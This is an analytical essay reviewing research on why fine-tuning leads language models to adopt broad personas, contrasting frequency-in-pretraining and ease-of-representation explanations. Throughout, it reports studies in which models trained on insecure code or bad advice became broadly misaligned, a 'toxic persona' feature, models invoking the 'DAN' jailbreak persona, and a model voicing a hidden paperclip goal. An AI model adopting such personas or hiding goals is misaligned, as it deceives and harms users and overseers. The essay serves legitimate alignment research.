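Betley and colleagues explain the bird result in Bayesian terms. They first compare the modern Assistant with a nineteenth-century persona, by which they mean any mixture of characters and behaviours that share the assumption that it is the nineteenth century. A modern assistant would hardly ever answer with nothing but obsolete names, so

P(bird data | nineteenth-century persona) ≫ P(bird data | modern Assistant)

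Suppose a nineteenth-century speaker would give one of these names half the time, and the modern Assistant would do so one time in a hundred. Each example then favours the older persona by 50 to 1, and 208 independent examples together favour it by about 10³⁵³ to 1. No realistic prior in favour of the modern Assistant could outweigh that.

The comparison is different for a persona that is Victorian about birds and modern about everything else. All the training prompts ask about birds, so this persona predicts the answers exactly as well as the general one:

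P(bird data | nineteenth century for birds only) = P(bird data | nineteenth-century persona)

The model could easily have learned the narrow rule, since the prompts are all the same simple request. The data fit both solutions equally well, so by the odds formula, the odds between them depend only on the prior.

Betley and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning penalises the narrow rule because it is more complex. They cite work by Turner and colleagues on harmful medical advice, in which a narrowly misaligned model needed larger weights than a broadly misaligned one to fit the training data equally well. Researchers could make the same measurement on the bird models, but even a positive result would not explain why the narrow rule is more complex. Betley and colleagues explain it with the simplest form of the frequency view. GPT-4.1 learned from many texts with nineteenth-century speakers, real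 and fictional, and from "zero instances" of a speaker who is Victorian only when naming birds, so it should devote more capacity to representing the first kind of speaker. Fine-tuning a small adapter on 208 examples probably changed the model's existing representations little, so the model used the one it already had of a nineteenth-century speaker.

They call these ideas "speculations" and point out that explaining a result afterwards is different from predicting it. The figure of zero is a reasonable assumption about GPT-4.1's training text, but they did not search the text to check it.

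Even if the explanation is right, it compares a common kind of character with one that is absent from the corpus. The frequency view makes the stronger claim that when a model has learned two personas, it will tend to adopt the more common one. The two solutions in the bird experiment also differ in breadth. The narrow persona needs a condition that switches it on only for birds, and the general persona does not. A preference for simpler rules would therefore predict the same result even if neither persona had appeared in the corpus.

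It is also unclear which characters to count. A commenter on the post by Marks and colleagues argued that because the modern internet is vastly larger than all the text from the 1800s, some obscure online subculture that enjoys archaic names might outweigh the real Victorians. The commenter admitted that this was a stretch without an actual example. But the point about counting is sound, because the relevant number is how many of the people in the corpus who would answer with these bird names are Victorian in other respects, and that may be far from the total number of Victorian speakers.

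### Frequency in the persona selection model

Marks and colleagues apply the same reasoning to fine-tuning in general in their persona selection model, published in February 2026. In their account, each training example favours the characters who would have given its answer. They expect a language model to reuse an existing persona because adapting one is easier than building something new, much as evolution adapted the same forelimb bones for different uses in different vertebrates. Pretraining has already produced a flexible ability to imitate people with all sorts of goals, and developers mostly train for behaviour that a human-like character could show.

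Marks and colleagues claim less for the model than its name may suggest. In their account, fine-tuning leaves a distribution over Assistant personas, which the conversation narrows further, so the Assistant need not be one consistent character. They allow for abilities that no persona in the corpus had, such as calling tools in the syntax Anthropic's models use. They leave open how much of an AI assistant's behaviour its persona explains. They also describe a stricter view, on which fine-tuning only conditions the pretrained predictor on new evidence, and consider it somewhat stronger than the evidence supports.

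They do not claim that a persona's weight in the distribution is proportional to how often it appears in the corpus, but that step is easy to supply. Suppose that 99 of every 100 people who begin a document in a certain way are sincere and one is joking. A model that minimises its prediction error will learn to continue the document sincerely about 99% of the time. If both kinds of writer are equally likely to produce a given fine-tuning set, Bayes' rule leaves the odds at 99 to 1 in favour of the sincere persona. This is probably the best theoretical argument for the frequency view. Its weak point is that developers usually fine-tune a model that has already had extensive training as an assistant, and its odds in a chat may no longer match those in the corpus.

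Some of the behaviour that Marks and colleagues describe looks like a return to what is common in pretraining data. They gave Claude Opus 4 the opening of a private thought in which it must avoid revealing its secret goal, and let it finish the sentence. Any goal would have fitted, and the model wrote that it wanted to make paperclips, a stock example in writing about AI takeover. They think it very unlikely that the model's later training encouraged this goal. AI assistants also refer to "our ancestors", and a Claude model running a vending business once promised to deliver to a customer in person and said it was wearing a blazer and tie. Humans wrote most first-person text, so a model that lapses into the typical author will describe a human life. However, these are selected examples, and they come from prompting models, not from fine-tuning them on ambiguous data.

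Marks and colleagues come closest to a claim about frequency when they advise developers to add stories about admirable AI characters to the training text. They cite *Alignment Pretraining*, in which extra descriptions of good or bad AI behaviour made the finished assistant behave better or worse, respectively.

### The careless programmers

Frequency can also count against the persona selection model. The same commenter pointed out that most people who write insecure code are careless or badly trained, and very few are malicious. If fine-tuning favors common personas, a model fine-tuned on insecure code should write bad code but otherwise behave decently. Emergent misalignment would then be evidence against the persona selection model. The commenter added that supporters could have explained the absence of the effect just as easily, so predictions made in advance would be stronger evidence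 than explanations of known results.

One author replied that the training examples do not look like ordinary carelessness. The Assistant fills in only a few lines of a template, those lines always contain a vulnerability, and in roughly a sixth of the examples they include an unrequested command that gives every user full access to a file. Such answers are better evidence of malice or sarcasm than of good intentions. The author also argued that comparing the fine-tuned model with the original removes the effect of how common malicious people were to begin with.

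A calculation shows how far this answers the objection. Suppose the prior odds of malice to carelessness are 1 to 1,000, and the whole dataset is 50 times as probable if the author is malicious as it is if the author is careless. The posterior odds are then 1 to 20, so the probability of malice rises from about 0.1% to about 5%. The same likelihood ratio would raise the probability whatever the starting odds were, but the final probability also depends on the prior, and carelessness is still much more likely. This fits the insecure-code experiment, in which most answers were still not misaligned.

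The reply defends the persona selection model by appealing to the likelihood. On this reading, malice spread because it explained the data better than carelessness did, even though it was rarer. If so, the experiment does not support the claim that common personas are adopted first, and anyone defending that claim has to look for cases where both characters fit the data equally well.

### Personas that exist before fine-tuning

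A prior over personas makes sense only if the model already represents personas before fine-tuning, and there is fairly good evidence that it does. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They trained it on text from GPT-4o's pretraining data because they hypothesised that the features important for generalisation form during pretraining. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice about subjects such as health and car maintenance, and looked for features that had become more active.

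The researchers picked the 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million, whose activity had risen most, and tested each by adding it to the model's activations. Ten of them strongly controlled misalignment. Adding the most powerful, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and subtracting it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. According to OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a summary of the same research, subtracting it almost completely suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code but not by bad legal advice. In pretraining text, the feature is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, among them a Nazi war criminal and a fictional villain.

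Wang and colleagues also produced broad misalignment through reinforcement learning, using a grader that rewarded incorrect answers. A score carries much less information than a written answer, so they suggest that misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it. Some of these models referred in their written reasoning to characters such as "AntiGPT" and "DAN". DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", is a persona that users had asked chatbots to adopt to get around their restrictions. The models had apparently picked up a role from existing text.

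OpenAI reports that training on only 120 examples of secure code brought the misalignment of a model trained on insecure code back to 0%. This quick recovery suggests that the model still had a strong tendency to act as the ordinary Assistant. But the developer's own training had strengthened that persona, so the result is poor evidence about the effect of frequency in pretraining.

Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, investigated when such representations form. They used OLMo-3-7B, an open model with saved copies from many points in its pretraining, and examined 17 of them. At each point they had the model continue descriptions of a character with a given trait and of a character with the opposite trait. They kept only the coherent continuations that expressed the intended character, and calculated

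persona vector = average activation with the trait − average activation with its opposite

If adding this vector to the activations made the model's answers show more of the trait, the vector had captured something the model uses. Working vectors appeared after 0.22% of pretraining. They may form earlier, since the method needs a model that can already write coherently. Vectors from these early checkpoints also steered the finished chat model, although the earliest pointed in a rather different direction from their final versions (cosine similarity of about 0.3). Results were similar for a second model, Apertus-8B.

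The Assistant seems to have precursors of the same kind. In Anthropic's *assistant axis* research, the direction in a model's activations that distinguishes the Assistant from other characters looked very similar before and after post-training. In the pretrained models, it was already associated with therapists, consultants and coaches.

Nadaf tested whether misalignment can spread without a pre-existing structure. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct processed the same answers twice, once after a system prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful. Because the answers were identical, the difference in activations reflected who was supposed to be speaking. For each of four subject areas, Nadaf summarised this difference as a four-dimensional subspace of the 5,120-dimensional activation space. The four subspaces overlapped 657 times as much as random ones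 would.

Nadaf then fine-tuned the model in a way that normally produces broad misalignment, while removing the shared subspace from its activations at every step. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0%, whereas removing a random subspace of the same size left them at 27.5%. Adding the persona subspace to the model without fine-tuning raised misaligned answers to as much as 45.4%, but adding a random vector of the same length produced none.

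This is strong evidence that the structure is involved in emergent misalignment. But the model without the subspace also failed to learn the harmful behaviour in the training set, so the intervention may have removed its ability to play any bad character. Nadaf also extracted the subspace from a model that had already been trained to follow instructions, so pretraining may have created it, or the later training may have created or sharpened it. Removing the subspace after fine-tuning was much less effective and eliminated only 36% of the misalignment, so a model that has already adopted the behaviour may have other ways of expressing it.

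Research of this kind may also overstate how much fine-tuning reuses from pretraining. Marks and colleagues warn that features carried over from pretraining may be easier to interpret than features learned afterwards. If so, researchers will mostly find the carried-over features.

### Why existence is not yet frequency

A model that learned the adopted persona in pretraining probably learned competing personas too. GPT-4o presumably represented both the careless programmer and the villain when fine-tuning began. This is compatible with the views based on ease of representation and on resemblance. To support the frequency view, a study would have to show that the adopted persona was more common in pretraining than other personas the model had learned that also fitted the data. Wang and colleagues identified the passages that most strongly activate the toxic persona feature, but they did not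 estimate how much of the corpus contains such characters or the competing ones.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that the effect of the "evil" vector levelled off by about 12 billion tokens (the word fragments that models process), while humour had barely emerged by the end of pretraining. They write that more prevalent and behaviourally simpler traits appear earlier. But they did not measure prevalence, and with only four traits they could not have separated its effect from that of simplicity. Crude malice may appear early because it is common on the web, or because it is much easier to imitate than humour.

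The early levelling-off could also mean that frequency matters only up to a threshold. A model needs some number of examples to form a persona, and after that more of them might make no difference. OLMo-3 went on to train on trillions more tokens, which must have included much more malice, but the vector's effect did not increase to match. This does not refute the frequency view, because in the Bayesian account the prior depends on a persona's share of the text. If the mixture of text stayed roughly constant, that share would not have risen with the total count.

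A second commenter on the post by Marks and colleagues proposed separating a persona's "measure", meaning how simple or common it is, from how far gradient descent must travel to reach it from the current model. "Measure" still combines frequency with simplicity, but the commenter also suggested an experiment that could isolate frequency. Researchers would write documents about two AI assistants who both like going to the beach. John also likes football and Renaissance art, and Sam likes basketball and art of the Dutch Golden Age. After training a model on the documents, they would fine-tune it to like the beach, which fits both characters, and find how many more documents about John it takes before the model reliably says that it likes football. Unlike the bird experiment, this compares two characters who are both present in the text and about equally complex.

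### Famous and obscure figures

The closest existing evidence on frequency compares characters who differ in fame. It comes from *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026), which is mainly about whether a model that plays a historical figure also changes what it represents internally as true. To check that their methods produced the intended characters, Sturgeon and colleagues measured how often Llama 3.3 70B adopted each of 15 personas. Ten were real people, including Charles Darwin, Marie Curie, Thucydides and Richard Nixon, and five were generic types, such as a Victorian spiritualist and a 1930s radio engineer.

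In one condition, the prompt contained up to 32 questions and answers in which the character gave biographical facts without stating a name. The researchers then asked about the character's name, birthplace, era, occupation and most important person. They sampled five answers to each question, and a second language model judged whether each answer was in character. With one or two facts, the model never adopted the persona. The average adoption rate was 10% with six facts, 25% with ten and 50% with 32. With 32 facts, the more famous characters reached 80 to 100%, while more obscure ones stayed at 0%.

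Berczi, Kim and colleagues, in *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, gave the same model harmless facts about Hitler in the prompt. Its alignment score on unrelated questions dropped from about 92 to about 53, and it identified as Hitler half the time after only about six facts. The 15 personas of Sturgeon and colleagues needed around 32 facts on average to reach the same rate. The frequency view would predict this difference, since Hitler is one of the most written-about people in history, but the two studies used different facts and the comparison is rough.

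The split by fame is large enough to take seriously, but the characters also differed in other ways, and Sturgeon and colleagues did not vary fame experimentally. The five generic types are a particular problem because they are not specific individuals. A radio engineer, for example, has no name or fixed biography, yet two of the five test questions are about name and birthplace. If these five characters all stayed at 0%, an overall average of 50.4% would mean that the ten real people averaged about 76%. Part of the apparent effect of fame could be a difference between individuals and types.

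Fame also affects how well the facts identify someone. A model has learned a great deal about Darwin, so each detail in the prompt is much more probable if the speaker is Darwin than if the speaker is anyone else. It may have learned so little about an obscure person that the correct details are barely more probable for that person than for a stranger. Suppose that both start at odds of one to a million against the Assistant, and that the facts are independent. If each fact is ten times as probable under Darwin, 32 facts raise his odds to 10²⁶ to 1. If each is only 1.1 times as probable under the obscure person, 32 facts multiply the odds by about 21, to about 1 to 47,000. The model would then adopt Darwin's persona but not the obscure person's, although both started at the same odds.

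Frequency still matters in this example, because the model learned Darwin's biography from the many documents that recount it. But it acts through the likelihood, by making the evidence more informative. The frequency view of ambiguous fine-tuning predicts an advantage for the common persona even when the evidence fits both personas equally well, and Sturgeon and colleagues' comparison cannot show whether that advantage exists. Fame also does not predict every sign of adoption. In a separate measurement of the model's activations, the facts had the largest effect for the generic radio engineer and one of the smallest for Nixon.

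Fine-tuning produced no comparable split. Sturgeon and colleagues trained a separate adapter for each character on 300 answers written in character, and adoption averaged 98.4%. Obscurity may still matter after fine-tuning, because adoption was so close to its maximum for every character that these results could hardly have revealed an effect of fame. The training data were unambiguous. One of Darwin's answers begins with his name, so no other character fits it. The researchers also tested the fine-tuned models with a system prompt that described the persona, and that prompt alone produced 100% adoption in the model without fine-tuning.

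## The view that easily represented solutions win

Betley and colleagues explain the bird-name models by proposing that a rule confined to birds is hard for the model to represent because no speaker in the corpus followed such a rule. A second view agrees that the rule is hard to represent but drops the claim about the corpus. Fine-tuning works on features the model already has, and on this view it adopts whichever solution those features can express with the least change to the weights, however often that solution appeared in pretraining. Researchers can test this without searching a corpus by measuring how large a change each solution needs.

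### Forcing a narrow solution

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) made the most direct measurements in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*. They studied why a model trained on narrowly harmful data learns the broad solution, emergent misalignment, rather than the narrow one. To compare the two solutions, they needed a model that had learned the narrow one, but ordinary fine-tuning did not produce one. In an early round of experiments, a chat model trained on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones.

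The model still became broadly misaligned when good advice on other subjects was added and bad medical advice made up only a sixth of the data. The added advice should have helped prevent this, since a broadly misaligned model predicts such advice badly. At a dilution of 1 to 12, the broad misalignment disappeared, but so did most of the narrow misalignment, and the model gave bad advice on fewer than 5% of medical questions.

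The researchers then added a penalty based on KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

loss = prediction error on bad medical advice + λ × KL divergence from the original chat model on other subjects

For the second term, GPT-4o rewrote each medical question, with its good and bad answers, as a close parallel on another subject, such as finance. The penalty therefore grew whenever the model changed the probability it assigned to good or bad advice outside medicine. With a large enough λ, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions. Weaker penalties sometimes appeared to work, but broad misalignment returned when the researchers scaled up the weight changes, so they excluded those models from the comparison.

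The model can therefore represent the narrow solution and act on it, so an inability to do either does not explain why ordinary fine-tuning favours the broad solution.

### Efficiency and stability

Soligo and colleagues trained matched pairs of narrow and general models in three ways: with a single vector added to the activations, a rank-1 adapter, and a rank-32 adapter, always at layer 24 of 48. They called a solution efficient if it reached a low loss with a small parameter norm, meaning a small overall change to the weights. They measured this by scaling each trained change by a range of factors and recording the loss on the bad medical advice at each size. The narrow solutions typically needed a larger norm to reach their lowest loss. Even then, their loss was higher than that of the general solutions, although the data covered only medicine.

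For stability, they mixed each trained change x with noise y at right angles to it:

x′ = √(1 − ε²) x + ε y

The weighting keeps the overall size constant, so only the direction changes. At ε = 0.6, for example, x keeps 80% of its weight. The narrow solution's loss rose faster with ε than the general solution's in all three setups. When the researchers removed the penalty from models that had learned the narrow solution and continued training them on the medical data, the models drifted back to the general solution and became broadly misaligned.

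Oddly, a broadly malicious model predicts bad medical advice better than a narrow model that specializes in it. One untested explanation is that the narrow model has to classify each question as medical or not before it answers, and some questions are ambiguous, such as one about jaw pain that could be medical or dental. Rare confident mistakes raise the average loss sharply, because the loss on each example is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the expected answer. Suppose the narrow model gives the expected answer a probability of 0.9 on 99 questions out of 100 and 0.001 on the remaining one, which it misclassifies as non-medical. Its average loss is 0.173. A model that is always malicious and always gives the expected answer a probability of 0.85 has a lower average loss, 0.163, even though its average probability is also lower.

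If this is right, the dataset was not perfectly ambiguous. Over 6,000 examples, a loss difference of 0.01 per example compounds to odds of about 10²⁶ to 1. Some of the general solution's success would then come from the likelihood rather than the prior, which would make emergent misalignment a poor test of any view about priors.

The comparison is a little unfair to the narrow models, because they had to satisfy a penalty while the general ones only had to fit the data. A better optimised narrow solution might reach the same loss. But if one were close by, training should have found it once the penalty was removed, and it found the general solution instead. This may also be why Zhang and colleagues found no step-size schedule that led to better behaviour elsewhere at the same training loss.

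The advantage of the general solution depends on varied data. When the team trained on a few examples repeated many times (about four examples for the rank-1 adapter and 15 to 25 for the rank-32 one), the model learned a narrow solution without any penalty. However, it gave bad medical advice less often, and some of these models gave all their misaligned answers in Mandarin. With so few examples, memorising them may be easier than becoming malicious.

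Evidence also suggests that the general solution uses something the model already had. Soligo and colleagues found that fine-tuning on different harmful datasets converged on the same linear representation of misalignment. Zhang and colleagues found that fine-tuning shifted activations for unrelated test questions in much the same directions as activations for the training prompts. The shifts were more similar where the two sets of activations already overlapped. Their predictions of alignment scores also worked with activations from the pretrained model, before any assistant training.

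### Influence on pretraining text

Soligo and colleagues also report that general misalignment is "more influential in the pre-training distribution" than narrow misalignment. This appears to support the frequency view, because a direction that matters to the model's predictions over a large body of ordinary text was presumably learned from that text. Writing of all kinds includes villains, cynics and internet trolls, but it very rarely includes people who are malicious only about medicine.

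However, a direction can be influential because it matters slightly in very many passages, because it matters a great deal in a few, or because it strongly changes the model's output wherever it is active, so its influence does not measure how often it matters. The last explanation is plausible because, in the early experiments, the general solutions moved the model's answers about twice as far from the original chat model as the narrow ones did, even on medical questions. The team suggested that the misalignment direction might have an unusually strong effect on later layers. Such a direction would look influential on almost any text, including text with no malice in it.

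The behaviours being compared also differ in breadth. A behaviour meant to appear only in medical contexts should have little effect on text about football or tax law, so any broad behaviour would probably score higher than its narrow version, whether or not people in the corpus behaved that way. A fairer test would compare the influence of two equally broad solutions whose counts in the corpus are known to differ. Unlike the efficiency and stability measurements, this result connects the preferred solution to pretraining, but it fits both views.

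### Extractability, an earlier form of the idea

The idea that ease decides is older than chat models. In 2021, Lovering and colleagues proposed that two quantities jointly predict which feature a fine-tuned model will use. One is the extractability of the correct feature relative to that of a superficial rival, and the other is the share of disambiguating examples in the fine-tuning data. They defined

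relative extractability = bits needed to encode the rival ÷ bits needed to encode the correct feature

so that a value above 1 means the correct feature is the easier one.

In a test with number sequences, the rival feature was always the presence of the number 2. When the correct feature was the presence of the number 1, which is about equally easy to detect, a network made no errors after training on data in which only one example per thousand distinguished the two features. When the correct feature was that the first and last numbers match, which takes about a thousand times as many bits to detect, the network kept using the rival even when much of the training set contradicted it. The network started from random weights, so the difference in ease came from the features and the network's design. Ease can therefore decide which feature a network uses even without pretraining.

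Lovering and colleagues then fine-tuned pretrained models on 20 grammatical tasks. In one, the correct feature was that the verb agrees with its subject, and the rival was that the noun just before the verb is singular. For each task, they found the smallest share of disambiguating examples that led to nearly perfect performance. This share was smaller when the correct feature was easier relative to its rival, with a rank correlation of −0.82 for BERT and −0.67 for T5. When the correct feature was the easier one, models used it without any disambiguating examples.

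Some of the RoBERTa models that Warstadt and colleagues tested did not use grammatical rules they could learn, which may also be because they could extract other rules more easily. Lovering and colleagues noted that they had not shown the relationship between ease of extraction and use to be causal.

Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, extended the test to reinforcement learning with GPT-2. In one task, the reward favoured a positive continuation of a film review if the prompt included a rating above 6 out of 10, and a negative one otherwise. The word "review" appeared before the high ratings, so models could use it as a cue instead. When training included no prompts that separated the two cues, models earned more reward on such prompts in tasks where the correct cue was relatively easy to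 extract. Models also needed more of these prompts to learn harder cues: 1% of training prompts to tell "film" from "movie", 5% for the rating, and 50% for a task based on counting white space. In that last task, GPT-2 seems to have learned to write negative reviews regardless of the prompt.

Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, looked for similar preferences without fine-tuning. They gave two versions of GPT-3 a prompt with 16 labelled examples, such as positive film reviews marked 1 and negative restaurant reviews marked 0. Both versions labelled new reviews by sentiment far more often than by topic, length or punctuation. On tasks that require comparing two texts, the original version tended to use surface cues such as shared words, while the version trained to follow instructions tended to use meaning.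 The two versions also differed in pretraining data, so either the data or the instruction training could explain this difference.

Strong preferences were hard to reverse. When Si and colleagues wanted the instruction-trained version to use the superficial feature, it did so on 30.5% of test items. Disambiguating examples raised this by 21 percentage points and written explanations by 34, but the model kept using sentiment rather than punctuation despite both instructions and disambiguating examples. These studies used old models and simple features, and none measured how often the features occurred in pretraining.

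### One corpus, 278 models

If frequency alone determined which solution a model adopts, models pretrained on the same text should resolve the same ambiguity in the same way. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, pretrained a small transformer 278 times on one synthetic corpus, varying only the initial weights and the order of the data. The corpus consisted of geometric statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. It did not include the cities' coordinates, so each model had to work out some kind of map on its own.

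They then fine-tuned every model on a new task, giving the angle between two lines that each join two cities. In each training example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. A rule that works for any four cities and a rule that works only within each group fit these examples equally well, but test questions that mix the groups distinguish the two rules.

Accuracy on the mixed questions ranged from 0.07 to 0.50, although the models' pretraining losses were all within 5% of one another. Only 15 models reached 0.30, and 216 showed no real generalisation. Most of these had learned the training task well, since the median accuracy on new questions within a group was 0.89. Changing the order of the fine-tuning data made much less difference than changing the pretraining seed, except for models near the borderline.

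Yang and Park traced the difference to the models' internal maps. Accuracy on mixed questions rose from 0.17 to 0.90 when they supplied each city's true coordinates to the network throughout training, but stayed at 0.17 when they supplied shuffled coordinates. Pulling two poor models' internal activations towards those of one of the best models raised their accuracy to 0.28 and 0.27. Training a poor model to imitate the good model's outputs left it at 0.07, although this made their answers on the pretraining text even more similar. A similar transfer in the language model Pythia-160M raised accuracy from 0.22 to 0.40 on questions that combine two separately learned facts.

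Models that generalised better also tended to change their weights less during fine-tuning (r = −0.40). When Yang and Park limited how fast a model's internal map could change, models with good maps could still learn the angle task, while those with poor maps struggled even with questions within a group. These results are close to what the view predicts, which is that a model learns a general solution easily if its representation already supports one, and otherwise fits the examples by changing its representation.

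Every model was trained on the same statements the same number of times, so counts cannot explain the spread between models, though they could still affect the average. Yang and Park also pretrained models on a corpus in which no statement linked a city in the Americas to one elsewhere. None of 30 fine-tuning runs from these models generalised to mixed questions, and later training on statements that supplied the missing links did not help. The corpus therefore limited how well models could generalise, and how close a given model came to that limit depended on chance.

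The study does not identify what makes a map good. A linear probe of the pretrained models, for example, ranked only 7 of the 15 best maps in its top tenth. Unless ease is measured in advance, the view risks becoming circular, because one could call whatever solution the model adopts the easy one.

### Measuring ease before fine-tuning

Mehri and Schütze (2026) provide such a measure in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*. They took relations that models already know, such as the continent a place is in, and assigned each answer an arbitrary animal. If Europe is assigned "crab", the model learns during fine-tuning that the emblem of Paris in a certain novel shows a crab. The training data does not include the rule that the animals stand for continents. The model can memorise a separate animal for each place or learn that European places have crabs, and both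 solutions fit the training examples perfectly. The test is whether it answers "crab" for Munich, which was not in those examples.

Before fine-tuning, Mehri and Schütze trained a linear classifier to predict the original answer from the model's activations for each subject. Across 70 relations, the classifier's accuracy correlated with later generalisation in each of eleven models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.92. Every model learned its training examples completely, so the differences in generalisation were not due to incomplete training.

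A relation the model knows well might be both more readable and more likely to generalise. Controlling for the model's ability to state the original facts lowered the correlations only to between 0.79 and 0.86, so a model can state a fact reliably without being able to generalise from it. Controlling for how often the subjects appeared in Dolma, a large open corpus, lowered the correlations to between 0.85 and 0.91. With both controls, and others for the numbers of subjects and answers, they were still between 0.70 and 0.82.

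The fine-tuned models' mistakes were also related to the classifier's rankings. When a model gave the wrong animal, that animal was often the one assigned to an answer the classifier had ranked highly for that place. The classifier's top three answers accounted for 21.5% of errors, and the model's own top three accounted for 11.5%. If the errors had been unrelated to the place, these figures would have been 8.8% and 7.3%.

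This is the best evidence that ease, measured in advance, predicts which solution a model adopts. It is still correlational, because Mehri and Schütze did not change how readable any relation was. Their control for frequency also counts only mentions of the subject, such as Paris, and not passages that mention both Paris and Europe. Studies of factual recall found that recall depends on joint mentions, so the control may have missed much of frequency's effect.

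### Equal numbers of right and wrong answers

Writing the pretraining corpus so that two rival solutions appear equally often holds frequency fixed more directly. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) trained small models from scratch on mathematical problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one. The errors were random in some corpora and coherent in others, where one false rule produced every incorrect solution to a given type of problem.

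The obvious test is whether the model finds the correct solution more probable than the incorrect one, but this test is biased when errors can take many forms. A model that only reproduces frequencies gives half its probability to the correct solution and divides the other half among all the possible errors, so the correct solution beats each of them individually. Krestnikov therefore calculated

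share = P(correct) ÷ (P(correct) + total probability of all possible errors)

which is exactly 50% for a model that matches frequencies.

When correct and incorrect solutions were equally frequent, a model with 86 million parameters modestly preferred correct solutions over random, unpredictable errors, with the correct solution's share at 59.0%. Smaller models showed no such preference on this corpus. With coherent errors, which followed a rule, the share was between 43.5 and 48.8%, so there was no preference for correct solutions. About half of the shortfall from 50% disappeared in problems where the correct and incorrect solutions had the same length.

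Krestnikov first explained this by compression, arguing that a random error must be memorised separately for each problem, while a coherent system of errors takes little more space than the truth. He withdraws that explanation in the current version of the paper, because false rules that required more stored constants did not lose a larger share. The share depended instead on whether the model could predict which error it would see. In models with between 418 million and 3.08 billion parameters, the correct share was about 55 to 57% when the choice of error was random. It fell to about 43 to 45% when a visible digit in the problem determined the error, although the correct solution remained more probable than that particular error. This account is incomplete, because some of the fall may reflect lower confidence in the correct solution, and one simple false rule in a different corpus did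 lose ground to the truth, with the correct share at 55.6%.

Unequal counts had a large effect. When coherent errors made up 60% of the solutions, the model preferred the false one in 72% of pairs, and when they made up 80%, it did so in 90%. These figures use a different measure from the share, but they suggest that a moderate difference in frequency can outweigh the advantage that unpredictable errors gave the truth. Krestnikov did not fine-tune the models, so the experiment doesn't show how fine-tuning would affect this preference.

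### Four regimes in a solvable network

In the diagonal linear networks that Anguita and colleagues analysed, fine-tuning finds the solution with the smallest total penalty, and the form of the penalty depends on the initial weights. The analysis covers four regimes. A network is "rich" if it changes its features during fine-tuning, which favours solutions that use few features. It is "lazy" if it mostly keeps its features unchanged and spreads weight over many of them. In the table, b is a feature's weight in the fine-tuned solution and p is its weight after pretraining.

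| Regime | Penalty, summed over features | Favoured solution |
|---|---|---|
| Rich, independent of pretraining | \|b\| | One that uses few features, old or new |
| Lazy, dependent on pretraining | b² ÷ \|p\| | One that uses features with large pretrained weights |
| Lazy, independent of pretraining | b² | One that spreads weight over many features, old or new |
| Rich, dependent on pretraining | Between the first two | One that uses few features, preferably familiar ones |

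Suppose two features always occur together in the fine-tuning data, their weights must add up to 1, and pretraining left them with weights of 4 and 1. In the lazy regime that depends on pretraining, the penalty is smallest when the network gives the stronger feature a weight of 0.8 and the weaker one 0.2, the same 4 to 1 ratio as the pretrained weights. The network will then mostly follow the stronger feature on inputs where the two disagree. In the lazy regime that is independent of pretraining, the network gives each feature a weight of 0.5.

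Anguita and colleagues prove that, beyond a certain point, strengthening a network's preference for few features weakens its dependence on pretraining, and vice versa. The balance depends on how large the early layers' initial weights are relative to those of the later layers. Smaller early weights make a network richer and less dependent on pretraining. They tested this on a classifier that they pretrained on 98 image categories and fine-tuned on two more. Scaling down the early layers improved its generalisation, though the order of individual settings was not always consistent.

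The 4 to 1 split looks like what the frequency view would predict, with weights in place of counts, but a pretrained weight in this theory reflects how strongly a feature affected the right answer in pretraining. Once there are at least as many pretraining examples as features, the network recovers these weights exactly, and further examples leave them unchanged. Repetition would then help a solution only up to a point. However, the theory does not model differences in how often individual features appear, and nobody has established which regime large language models are in.

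### Frequency as a cause of ease

Supporters of the frequency view can accept most of this evidence and reply that a model has efficient features for malice because malicious characters are common in the text it learned from. The measurements by Soligo and colleagues do not rule out this explanation, since they do not show why models develop such an efficient representation of misalignment.

The best support for the reply comes from research on factual relations. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied relations such as that between a country and its largest city. For each relation, they fitted a linear map from the model's activations for the subject to its answer. They then measured how often they could use the map to edit a subject's activations and change the model's answer to one they chose. In OLMo-7B,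 success correlated at 0.82 with how often the subject and answer appeared together in pretraining, but only at 0.66 with how often the subject appeared at all. Mehri and Schütze controlled for the second kind of frequency, which is the weaker predictor.

Linear representations formed reliably once the paired terms in a relation had appeared together an average of about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for the smaller OLMo-1B. In the OLMo models, this held at every stage of pretraining that Merullo and colleagues examined. Rare relations could lack such a representation even when the model usually answered correctly. OLMo-7B named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time when given examples, but the linear edit worked in only 44% of cases, and stars had appeared with their constellations only about 21 times on average.

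Frequency seems to affect a model's representations in ways that its answers don't show. Merullo and colleagues used how linear a relation was to estimate how many times an answer had appeared in the corpus, and were within a factor of ten about 70% of the time. Estimates based on the model's accuracy and the probabilities it assigned were barely better than guessing the average. All of this evidence is correlational, and common relations may also be simpler.

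If frequency affects the choice only by making a solution easier to represent, both views are partly right, and adding examples of a persona to the corpus would still make a model more likely to adopt it. But frequency cannot be the only thing that makes a solution easy to represent. The network that kept using the easier rival solution in the number-sequence test had no pretraining, and Yang and Park's models differed widely even though their counts were identical. Measuring how much frequency and difficulty each contribute requires an experiment that varies them separately.

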